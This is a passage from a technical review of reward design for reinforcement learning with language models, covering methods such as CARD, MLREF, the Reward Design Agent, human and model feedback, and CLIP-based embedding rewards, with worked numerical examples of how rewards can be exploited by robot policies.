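Sun and colleagues reduced the number of training runs with a system called CARD, which tests a revised reward on recorded behaviour. Training on the first program leaves a collection of runs, some successful and some not. A sensible reward should rate the successful ones higher. CARD calculates the average reward per step for each run and checks whether

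$$\min_{\tau\in\text{successes}}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\;>\;\max_{\tau\in\text{failures}}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in run $\tau$. In practice the system accepts a reward that gets the order right at least 80% of the time. If the reward fails, CARD skips the training run and shows the language model a successful and a failed run as feedback.

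The test can detect the flaw in the first drawer reward in this report, which gave the open fraction at each step and a bonus of 10 for opening the drawer fully. Suppose the drawer opens by 2% per step. A successful run lasts 50 steps and receives 35.5, or 0.71 per step. A failed run that opens the drawer to 90% and holds it there until step 200 receives about 160, or 0.80 per step. Without discounting, the failed run gets the higher rating, so CARD would reject the reward.

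Discounting makes the formula less reliable. Later rewards count for less, but the sum is still divided by the full length of the run, so longer runs automatically rate lower. For example, a reward of 1 at every step contains no information about the task. With $\gamma=0.99$, it still passes the test when a successful run lasts 100 steps and a failed run lasts 500, because the runs rate 0.63 and 0.20. The test also can't judge whether a reward is easy to learn from. A purely sparse reward ranks the runs correctly but may give the agent no signal to learn from. CARD also needs at least one successful recorded run, and there may be none if the task is very hard.

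Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, with one program at a time and two rounds of revision. Its rewards matched or beat the expert ones on 10 tasks, and were clearly better on three of those. It used about 14,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A third round of revision improved results on two of the harder tasks but made them considerably worse on two others, perhaps because the model kept changing a reward that was already good.

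### Keeping the parts that work

Eureka is prone to the same problem. Each new prompt contains the best program from the latest batch, even if an earlier program scored higher. The search returns the best program overall, but after a bad round it continues from a worse one and can lose a useful term.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a reward function as a collection of separate terms, called modules. Each module is a small function with a name and a description. For example, one module might reward the gripper for approaching a handle. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. After each round, the system merges modules from the versions of the collection that scored well. If every version in a round falls too far below the best earlier score, the system returns to the previous collection and gives the model feedback on what failed.

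The reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules. Half of each module's weight comes from the language model's judgment and half from how closely the module's value followed the agent's performance during training. A close match is a reasonable clue that the module helps, though its value can rise along with performance without having caused the improvement.

With the same language model and a similar budget (81 training runs to Eureka's 80), MLREF had the best average on both groups of tasks. It led the next-best method by 25.2% on seven tasks labelled as locomotion and by 6.6% on ten manipulation tasks. However, Eureka came first on eight of the 17 individual tasks, MLREF on six, and a tree-search method on three.

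The cabinet task, which Liu and colleagues count as locomotion, probably explains much of the 25.2%. MLREF's policies opened the cabinet 99.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the nearest rival's. Expert rewards do poorly on this task, so normalising the score magnifies any gain. MLREF improved more steadily from round to round than Eureka, as it was designed to, but the evidence that it usually finds a better reward is weak.

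Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system on three tasks. The average result fell to 73.2% of the full system's without the collection of modules, and to 53.3% without the steps in which the model analyses the task and the training results. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with GPT-4o, from 2024, lowered it to 40.9%, so the choice of language model mattered more than any single part of the search.

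*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods such as Eureka need so much search because they write one complicated reward for the whole task. It instead divides the task into a series of short subtasks and has the language model write simpler rewards for them.

### Finding uncertain terms and tuning their numbers

A search over whole programs is a clumsy way to set numbers like the weight $w$ of the cup penalty. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, separates the two problems. The language model first writes several versions of each reward term. The system compares them as text and by the similarity of their embeddings, and gives term $i$ the uncertainty score

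$$U_i=1-\max(S_{\text{text}},S_{\text{semantic}}).$$

If the versions have a text similarity of 0.5 and a semantic similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.1. A high score means the model keeps writing the term in different ways, and the system then prompts it for alternatives.

The score measures only agreement, so it is low even if the model makes the same mistake every time. It would also be close to zero for the two drawer programs with $w=1$ and $w=0.1$, because their text is almost identical, even though they can lead to opposite behaviour.

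The second part of the method is meant to find such numbers. It tunes each term separately using Bayesian optimisation, according to how well the agent does on that aspect of the task. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of how the result depends on a setting and uses it to choose the next value to try. Tuning the terms separately saves effort when they are independent. In the drawer task they conflict, because the fastest way to open the drawer is also the worst for the cup. The method chooses weights for the combined terms afterwards, and the conflict would have to be resolved through these weights.

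Mo reports an average normalised score of 5.62 on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.66 for Eureka, and a success rate of 65.6% on the 20 two-handed tasks, against 55.3%. Ma and colleagues capped normalised scores at 3, which would make an average of 5.62 impossible. Mo's scores therefore weren't capped in the same way, and one or two tasks with extreme scores may account for much of the average. The success rates don't have this problem, so they are better evidence. The uncertainty score cut the number of training iterations by 20%, and Bayesian optimisation reached good settings 35% faster than a language model that adjusted the numbers directly.

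### Measuring what a reward encourages

Training statistics can also fail to show why a reward failed. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents prepare and deliver soup. In one layout, a counter separates the agents, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward, but the game's built-in dense reward gives 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. Agents trained on the dense reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none earned the task reward, and most contained only one onion.

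The researchers wrote a diagnostic program that takes a recorded moment and simulates the next step twice, once with an agent acting and once with it standing still. The difference between the two rewards shows what the reward function encourages at that moment. For example, picking up a worthless soup earned 5 more than standing still. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol received these measurements and revised the reward function.

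Its first repair penalised worthless soups, and the agents then delivered nothing. The second repair gave the agent that supplied the onions part of the credit when its partner put them in the pot. The return, measured by the task reward alone, rose from 0 to 110.7, and then to 128.7 after another round.

The results depended heavily on how the reward was split between the two agents. Under the final reward, putting an onion in the pot earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Giving all 6 points to the cook reduced the average return over five training runs by 67.7, to 0.4. The supplier then had little incentive to pass on onions. An onion earned the team 6 points in both versions, so a summary of the team's rewards would not have revealed the problem. It would not arise if both agents learned from the team's total instead of their own rewards.

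In new training runs, agents trained with the repaired reward had an average return of 87.2, compared with 65.1 for a search modelled on Eureka and 37.3 for the same language model with tools but without the diagnostic program. When the agents trained for twice as long, the lead over the Eureka-style search shrank to 4.9 points, which could be chance with five runs per method. The two searches that used tools also started from a worse reward than the Eureka-style search did.

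In a second layout, where all searches started from the same reward, the diagnostic program made little difference (380.4 with it and 372.1 without). Both tool-using versions beat the Eureka-style search, which scored 345.3. On a third task, in which two agents gather food together, the scores were 0.88 with the program and about 0.74 for both alternatives. Each method ran only one search per task. People also had to write a separate diagnostic program for each game, which means working out beforehand which actions a good reward should encourage.

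### Doing without the loop

Even a few rounds of training may be too many for robots that have no fast simulator with a tuned learning algorithm. ARCHIE, the system in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, prompts GPT-4 for a reward function only once. It still trains in simulation, and someone has to supply the simulator, a controller for the robot and functions that report contacts and positions.

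ARCHIE's success and failure tests, described above, take over some of the work of the loop. To keep an agent from collecting small rewards and never finishing, ARCHIE adds a final reward for passing the success test:

$$R_F=10\,T\,\max(B,1).$$

$T$ is the maximum number of steps in a run, and $B$ is the sum of the positive reward terms at the last step. As long as these terms are at least as high at success as they were earlier, the final reward is at least ten times the total the agent could have collected before then. In the first drawer example, with runs of up to 1,000 steps, fully opening the drawer would earn a final reward of 10,000. Holding it 90% open until the end would earn a total of about 900, without discounting.

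This makes the exact balance of the other terms less important and the success test more important. If GPT-4 left the cup out of the test, the robot would receive the 10,000 for opening the drawer even if it toppled the cup.

The researchers tested the formula on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulation. They had GPT-4 write ten rewards per task with the formula and ten without it, and trained ten agents on each. Agents trained on rewards written with the formula solved all three tasks consistently, while the others did so much less reliably. The rewards written without the formula are comparable to the first attempt of a system like Eureka, so the experiment did not test ARCHIE against a full search.

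The researchers then trained policies for ten tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, including pushing, picking up and inserting objects. Policies trained with ARCHIE's rewards had high success rates on most of the tasks, while those trained with simple hand-written rewards based on distance solved only a few. For some tasks, the researchers also had a physical robot follow the movements the policies had produced in simulation.

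## Who decides that a generated reward is good

The searches described above differ in how they write and revise reward code, but nearly all of them rely on the task metric to decide which version to keep. The argument that this is a weakness is short:

1. The loop keeps the reward function whose trained policy scores highest on the task metric.
2. A person wrote that metric, or a model inferred it, and it captures only part of what the user wants.
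3. The loop therefore inherits whatever the metric leaves out.

Ma and colleagues concede that Eureka's metric "may not fully align with human intent". A language model can still write a reward term for something the metric ignores, because the instruction mentions it or because it is common sense. But the search will tend to discard that term if it lowers the score.

Suppose the metric for the drawer task only checks whether the drawer is open. One reward produces a policy that opens the drawer carefully in 95% of runs and never topples the cup. Another produces a policy that yanks the drawer open in 99% of runs and topples the cup every time. The loop keeps the second reward because its policy scores higher on the metric.

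*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a version of Eureka for robots that have to work outside the simulator, describes the same problem. The search favours rewards without safety terms because a policy can often raise its simulated score by overloading the motors or moving unnaturally.

### The thrown package

A task from HumanoidBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, puts the argument to the test. The benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. The humanoid has to walk to a package, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to a target without losing its balance. The benchmark's success check, slightly simplified, is

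```python
distance = norm(package[:2] - destination[:2])
success = distance < 0.1
```

The `[:2]` limits the comparison to horizontal position. The check ignores the package's height, its speed and what set it in motion, so even a package in mid-air could pass. The run ends as soon as the check succeeds.

When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on this task, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and the check counted this as a success. They also describe kicking or throwing under the benchmark's hand-written reward. Eureka's language model had received the full instruction, including the part about the hands, but the metric didn't cover that part, and the statistics on individual reward terms didn't reveal the throwing.

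### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues developed the Reward Design Agent (RDA) at Meta to catch such behaviour by examining recordings of it. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven, from standing upright to stopping the package within 0.1 m of the target. GPT-5 then writes four reward functions per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid ones, with terms that correspond to the subtasks.

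After a policy has trained on each reward, GPT-5 receives frames from three of that policy's runs and the values of the reward terms. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and describes what the robot did. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round, where GPT-5 can reword one subtask before it revises the code. A search lasts five rounds.

Reaching the target is only one of the seven subtasks in the average. In one analysis in the paper, the scores average 0.64 even though the package stopped just short of the target and never triggered the success check.

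The researchers tested RDA on four humanoid tasks and 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill3, a newer version of the collection that Xie and colleagues used. They ran Eureka with the same language model, instructions and computing budget as RDA. They measured both the success rate and instruction alignment, which is how closely a policy's behavior matches the manner described in the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated videos of each policy from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

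| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the short tabletop tasks, Eureka's numerical feedback was nearly as good as RDA's visual analysis, although only RDA's policy learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions much less closely.

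RDA's own early rewards for the package had the same weakness. Success had already reached 1.0 while alignment was still 0.30, because the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and shoved it along. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and concluded that the reward for forward motion outweighed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms and changed the forward-motion term to

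$$r_{\text{forward}}=\bigl(1-e^{-\max(v,0)}\bigr)\,\min(c_L,c_R).$$

Here $v$ is the package's speed towards the target, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ score the contact of the left and right hand from 0 to 1. At 0.4 m/s the first factor is 0.33. If both hands score 0.9, the term is 0.30. If one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the term is 0.03, whereas multiplying by the average of the two scores would give 0.16. The package's speed therefore adds almost nothing to the reward if one or both hands lose contact with it.

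GPT-5 applied the same factor to the reward for getting closer to the target. In later rounds, alignment on this task rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

One experiment added the parts of RDA one by one to a Eureka-style search on the charger and package tasks. The plain search had an average alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Starting each round from the best policy so far raised these to 0.35 and 0.55, and adding the visual analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Adding subtasks brought alignment to 0.84 and success to 1.0. The visual analysis accounted for most of the improvement, but it probably changed both the choice of reward and the feedback for the next version, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

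RDA takes a lot of compute, at 240 to 360 GPU-hours for one humanoid task. Its subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it at the basket.

### How far to trust the alignment scores

The gap between 0.70 and 0.47 depends on GPT-4.1's judgment. Its 60 ratings per task even out random variation but not a consistent bias. RDA, unlike Eureka, selected policies that GPT-5 considered faithful to the instruction, which gave it an advantage when a related model graded the results on much the same question. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 as the grader to reduce this bias, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings.

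The low alignment of the hand-written rewards is less surprising given that their designers had never seen the instructions, which Lee and colleagues wrote later.

It is also unclear how the researchers converted the ratings to scores. According to the paper, they divided each rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but the hand-written reward for the package task scored 0.08. They may have subtracted 1 from each rating and then divided by 4. In that case, RDA's 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of 3.8 and Eureka's 0.47 to 2.9, where 4 means "mostly correct" and 3 "partially correct".

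It is easy to tell throwing a package from pushing it, so RDA probably follows instructions better. It is hard to say how much better without human ratings.

### Written feedback from people

A person can also replace the metric. In one experiment with Eureka, Ma and colleagues replaced the training statistics with written comments from someone who described how a simulated humanoid ran and what should change. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project two videos in random order, one of the policy that resulted from the comments and one of the policy trained on Eureka's best reward.

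A large majority preferred the policy based on comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a steadier gait. The task metric measured forward progress, so it would have scored the other policy higher.

*Text2Reward*, by Xie and colleagues, uses comments from users to revise the reward. After each round of training, the user watches a video of the policy and looks at its learning curve, but doesn't see the code. A four-legged robot told to "lie down" did so the wrong way up, because the instruction hadn't specified which side should face the ground. After one comment about the torso's orientation, the next reward fixed this.

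They also tested comments on stacking one cube on another, which their first rewards did not reliably solve. Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when GPT-4's initial prompt included an example reward. Without an example, the first rewards were worse and feedback helped less. The researchers wrote all the comments themselves, so it is unclear how well feedback from ordinary users would work.

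Comments also take time. A single Eureka search can train 80 policies, and few people would want to watch them all. Some faults, such as overloaded motors, may not be visible in a video.

### Comparing rewards with a person's rankings

People can also give their judgments once and reuse them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank examples of behaviour and then check whether a reward function ranks them the same way. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

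$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the researchers' example, a self-driving car earns a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person ranks staying parked above this policy but otherwise agrees with the reward. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6=0.67$. To match the person's ranking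 fully, a crash would need a return below −90.

Unlike a task metric, the coefficient can expose a flaw before any training. For example, with a cup penalty of $w=0.1$, the earlier drawer reward scores a hard yank higher than a careful pull in a short run. One comparison by a person who ranks the careful pull higher would reveal the problem. CARD's test is similar, but it only compares successes with failures. It would miss this flaw because the metric counts a yank that opens the drawer as a success.

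Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all the examples start from the same distribution of states and runs have no fixed end. But somebody has to provide the examples, and the ranking won't include a thrown package if nobody has thought of throwing it.

In one study, 11 practitioners had to choose good reward functions for the hungry-thirsty grid. Access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient raised their success rate by 41% compared with seeing only the reward functions, and 82% preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with people who tuned the rewards themselves. The coefficient led to policies with higher success rates and cut perceived workload by 30%, but participants still went through about 40 versions.

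### Metrics and preferences from models

A language model could also write the metric, which would save people's time. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system called LEARN-Opt that does this. Given a written description of the robot and the task, the language model works out what good performance would look like, proposes a measurement, and writes code that computes it and ranks the candidate rewards. The system creates three of these evaluators and picks the best reward by vote.

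The researchers ran ten searches on each of five simulated tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. On the cabinet task, they trained new policies on the best reward from the ten searches. These policies kept the drawer open 52% of the time, compared with 26% for Eureka's best reward and 36% for the simulator's original reward. The results varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute Eureka's failure to a mismatch between the task text and the source code in its prompt, not to the metric.

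The average over all ten searches was much worse. LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse than the original ones on all five tasks, and in the cabinet task, policies trained with them kept the drawer open only 15% of the time. A user would therefore need to run several searches and pick the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls made that final choice with metrics they wrote themselves, which LEARN-Opt users are not supposed to need.

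Using the study's own metrics during the search too raised the average speed of a four-legged robot from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the original reward. The inferred metrics were evidently worse guides on this task. The study also doesn't show whether inferred metrics can capture the manner of a movement, because its tasks were of the kind "run forward as fast as possible".

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind Eureka, uses a task for which a metric is hard to write. An agent in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 had to win races while obeying the rules "and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents using video and numerical driving data, and the system kept the agent that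 GPT-4.1 preferred overall. One of the researchers commented on that agent before the next round.

To check the results, the researchers still had to define sportsmanship in numbers. They limited how long an agent could touch other cars or be off the track, based on the worst values among five agents trained with an expert reward for GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent. All ten searches produced an agent within these limits, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten searches produced an agent within the limits, so choosing agents by GPT-4.1's preferences was not enough to keep the driving clean.

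GPT-4.1's preferences weren't bad, though. Ten people who knew the game compared the same kind of pairs from video, and two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 74% of the time. Its agreement fell to 71% with only the driving data and to 63% with only the video, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 also graded RDA's policies, from video alone. Racing is a different task, and the difference between two race agents may be harder to see than a thrown package, but the 63% agreement is a reason for caution about those grades.

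The five rewards used in training were those that best matched GPT-4.1's earlier preferences, as measured by a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. This filter was meant to save computing time. In a later analysis, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict which rewards would produce better agents, but each search collected ten per round, so the filter probably had little effect in these experiments.

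The same system trained agents to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible. It ran one search for each behavior, and human judges decided that both had worked.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

In *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues kept the task metric and put the missing requirements into the prompt. They told GPT-4 that a four-legged robot should run at 2 m/s and that the policy would later control a real robot, so the torso should stay near a height of 0.34 m and the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. They preferred this to adding safety penalties to a finished reward, because too large a penalty can make a robot overly cautious.

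On a real 5-metre track, the policy from plain Eureka did not walk. With the safety instructions, the robot averaged 1.21 m/s. This rose to 1.66 m/s when training also varied friction, mass and other physical properties within ranges chosen by GPT-4. An existing design by human experts reached 1.32 m/s.

The search still chose among rewards by their simulated score, so the instructions helped by changing the candidates. Instructions can only cover problems that somebody has foreseen, and the person writing them sometimes has to supply numbers too. For a task in which the robot balances on a yoga ball, GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to keep penalties small and a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for motor torque.

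### What reading the code can reveal

Researchers often mention readability as an advantage of reward code. For example, a careful reader of the first reward that GPT-5 wrote for the package task can see that the code calculates a term called "hand contact" from the position of the hands. A hand held 1 cm behind the package scores about 90% as much as a hand that touches it.

The weights have a more serious problem, which the first drawer reward also had. Success gives 8 and ends the run, while the other eleven terms together give up to 1.10 at every step. Lee and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so a policy that can collect more than 0.16 per step just outside the target gets a higher return by never finishing, if enough time remains. Standing upright alone gives up to 0.30 per step.

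Whether training will find that behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, the physics and the time limit, none of which appear in the reward function. RDA's search on this task soon produced policies that always succeeded.

Experts can also reject a good reward because it looks unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues found that a few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the hand-written ones but scored much higher on the metric. In Gran Turismo, the similarity between a generated reward and GT Sophy's was almost unrelated to how well the agent raced (a correlation of −0.18). The generated rewards differed mostly in their weights, and after the researchers adjusted these, the rewards were almost perfectly correlated with the best one. Weights are hard to judge by eye, as the two drawer programs showed.

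The metric is often easier to read than the reward. The package reward has twelve weighted terms, while its success check is two lines long and contains nothing about hands.

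## Scoring observations by embedding similarity

An embedding reward needs only a camera image and a sentence such as "the drawer is fully open", not the measured state variables that reward code needs. The designer has few or no weights to choose. The reward's quality depends on which images and sentences the encoder places close together, and therefore on the encoder's training.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

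Most embedding rewards use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. The researchers trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words or phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

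They first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This was inefficient, because people write very different things about similar pictures. CLIP has the easier task of matching whole captions to images. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

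The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second loss of the same form applies to the reverse task, finding the right image for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two losses. With $N=32{,}768$, a batch contains more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are correct.

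The loss depends only on differences between similarities. Suppose a batch had two captions, with similarities of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 for the wrong one. At $\tau=0.07$, its value at the start of training, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81, the same as if the similarities were 0.80 and 0.70. A cosine of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and no particular value shows that a goal has been reached.

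Most of the other captions in a CLIP training batch are about unrelated subjects, such as dogs or bridges, so an encoder can match a photograph of a cabinet to its caption without registering how far the drawer is open. CLIP does learn many finer distinctions from its large training set, but its loss doesn't require the similarity to rise steadily as a drawer opens.

### Plain similarity and the goal-baseline variant

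Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP's similarity as the only reward, without any further training of the encoder. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector of the goal text and $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector of the camera image in state $s$, the reward is

$$R(s)=\cos(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{s}).$$

The text encoder has to compute the goal's vector only once. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that the same formula works with a picture of the goal instead of a sentence.

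An invented example shows how scoring by embedding similarity can go wrong. Its vectors have three numbers each, whereas CLIP's have hundreds. The first number roughly represents "cabinet", the second "open", and the third everything else in the picture.

| Text or image | Vector |
|---|---|
| Goal text $g$: "the drawer is fully open" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Baseline text $b$: "a cabinet with a drawer" | (1, 0, 0) |
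| Image of the closed drawer | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Image of the open drawer, with clutter in view | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) |

All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. The closed drawer scores $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The open drawer scores $0.48\times0.8+0.36\times0.6=0.60$. The robot would get a higher reward by leaving the drawer shut, because the clutter makes up so much of the second image.

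Rocamonde and colleagues propose a correction called goal-baseline regularisation. The designer adds a neutral description of the scene, here $b$. The method draws the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$, and moves the image's vector $\mathbf{s}$ part or all of the way to the nearest point on that line:

$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\bigl\lVert\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\bigr\rVert^2.$$

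This equals the plain cosine when $\alpha=0$ and depends only on the position along the line when $\alpha=1$. In the example, the closed drawer lands a tenth of the way from $b$ to $g$, at (0.98, 0.06, 0), and the open drawer four fifths of the way, at (0.84, 0.48, 0).

| | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed drawer | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.838 |
| Open drawer, cluttered | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.992 |

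The open drawer ranks first for any $\alpha$ above about 0.11. But full projection ($\alpha=1$) discards everything off the line, even if it matters. If toppling the cup changed only the third number, an upright cup and a fallen one would get the same reward. The researchers therefore tune $\alpha$, and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

### Comparing the goal with other goals

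Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, deal with irrelevant detail by comparing the image with several goal texts at once. As in CLIP's own training, a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(o,l)=\frac{\exp\bigl(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\bigl(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\bigr)},\qquad r=\mathbf{1}\{p(o,l)>\beta\}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $o$ is the observation, and $l'$ ranges over a fixed list of goals that includes $l$. The agent receives a reward of 1 and the run ends once the probability of its own goal exceeds the threshold $\beta$.

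Suppose the list for the drawer has only two goals, and the vector $b$ from the example now stands for "the drawer is closed". With $\tau=0.1$, the image of the closed drawer gets a probability of 0.17 for "open", and the cluttered image of the open drawer gets 0.77. A threshold of 0.5 would reward only the open drawer. The clutter lowers the image's similarity to both texts, but the softmax depends only on the difference between the two similarities.

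The list has to contain the right alternatives, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when no goal on the list describes the image. If the list has no entry for an open drawer with a toppled cup, an image of that scene will probably count as "open". Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from tasks known to be possible in the environment, and left generating them with a language model to later work.

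Agents trained in a simulated home, where the tasks were to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where the task was to open a given app. The agents never received the true reward, but it rose along with the CLIP reward. There was a steady gap between the two because CLIP credited some false successes. On the phone, the goal "Screenshot of [app] on Android" led to better agents than "Open [app]", probably because the first wording resembles a caption and describes the finished state.

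### Change since the first frame

Another way to remove the background is to subtract it. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, compare the change in the agent's image with the change the user wants:

$$\phi(X_t)=\cos\bigl(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\bigr).$$

$X_0$ and $X_t$ are the first and current images, $G_0$ and $G_f$ show the starting point and the goal, and $\psi$ is the encoder. For $G_0$ and $G_f$, the user might supply photographs from the internet of a closed microwave and an open one.

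*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adapts the score to text. It replaces the goal images with an instruction $g$ and its opposite $b$, such as "open microwave" and "close microwave", and the cosine with a dot product. The new score measures how far the image's embedding has moved since the start along the line from $b$ to $g$. In the drawer example, with the closed drawer as the first image, the closed drawer scores 0 and the open one 0.28.

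Cui and colleagues tested their measure on recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. They ranked all the frames by similarity to a goal and checked how many of the top 25 met it. With CLIP and goal images from the same kitchen, 90.8% did. The share fell to 60.7% with pictures from the internet, 41.9% with drawings, and 9.8% with text. About 11.4% of randomly picked frames would have met the goal, so text did no better than chance in this test.

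They also found that the scores changed with the viewpoint and that they often had to remove the robot's arm from view because it blocked the object. The method requires a change in the object's appearance and works poorly when the goal depends on position.

### One score for a whole video

A single image can't show movement. A drawer that is half open may be opening or closing. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore embed a video of the entire run. Their encoder, S3D, learned from instructional videos of people doing everyday activities. The method reduces each run of 128 images to 32 frames and gives a single reward at the last step, $T$:

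$$r_T=v_{\text{video}}\cdot v_{\text{task}},\qquad r_t=0\ \text{ for all earlier steps}.$$

One vector represents the video of the run, and the other represents the task description. The agent learns how well the run matched the description, but not which of its actions helped.

The researchers tested text descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer" on three simple Meta-World tasks. Agents trained on this reward collected more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with two imitation methods, each given a single demonstration. Such methods normally need many demonstrations, so they were weak baselines here. The researchers also used the true reward to decide which version of each policy to keep, but a user with only a text description couldn't do that. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object but didn't finish the task.

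The description can also be a video of the task. An agent trained this way copied some of the demonstrator's style, including an unnecessary twist of the wrist when opening a cabinet. The researchers also made a reward for closing a drawer by taking the vector for a video of a robot pushing a red button, subtracting the vector for "red button" and adding the one for "green drawer". This worked better than the text description alone.

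When Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last image of each run, the agents learned almost nothing. They attribute this to the lack of information about movement in a single image. The choice of tasks and encoder may matter as much, because Rocamonde and colleagues had considerable success with still images of poses.

### The potential in Reward-Zero

*Reward-Zero*, from March 2026, combines similarity to the goal with a penalty for looking like the starting image. Zhang and colleagues define the potential of a state as

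$$\Phi(s)=\alpha\cos\bigl(f_I(s),f_T(g)\bigr)-(1-\alpha)\cos\bigl(f_I(s),f_I(s_0)\bigr),$$

with $\alpha=0.7$. Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $s_0$ is the first state of the run. With the example vectors, and the closed drawer as the first image, the closed drawer has a potential of $0.7\times0.64-0.3\times1=0.148$. The open drawer has $0.7\times0.60-0.3\times0.864=0.161$. The penalty is just large enough to put them in the right order.

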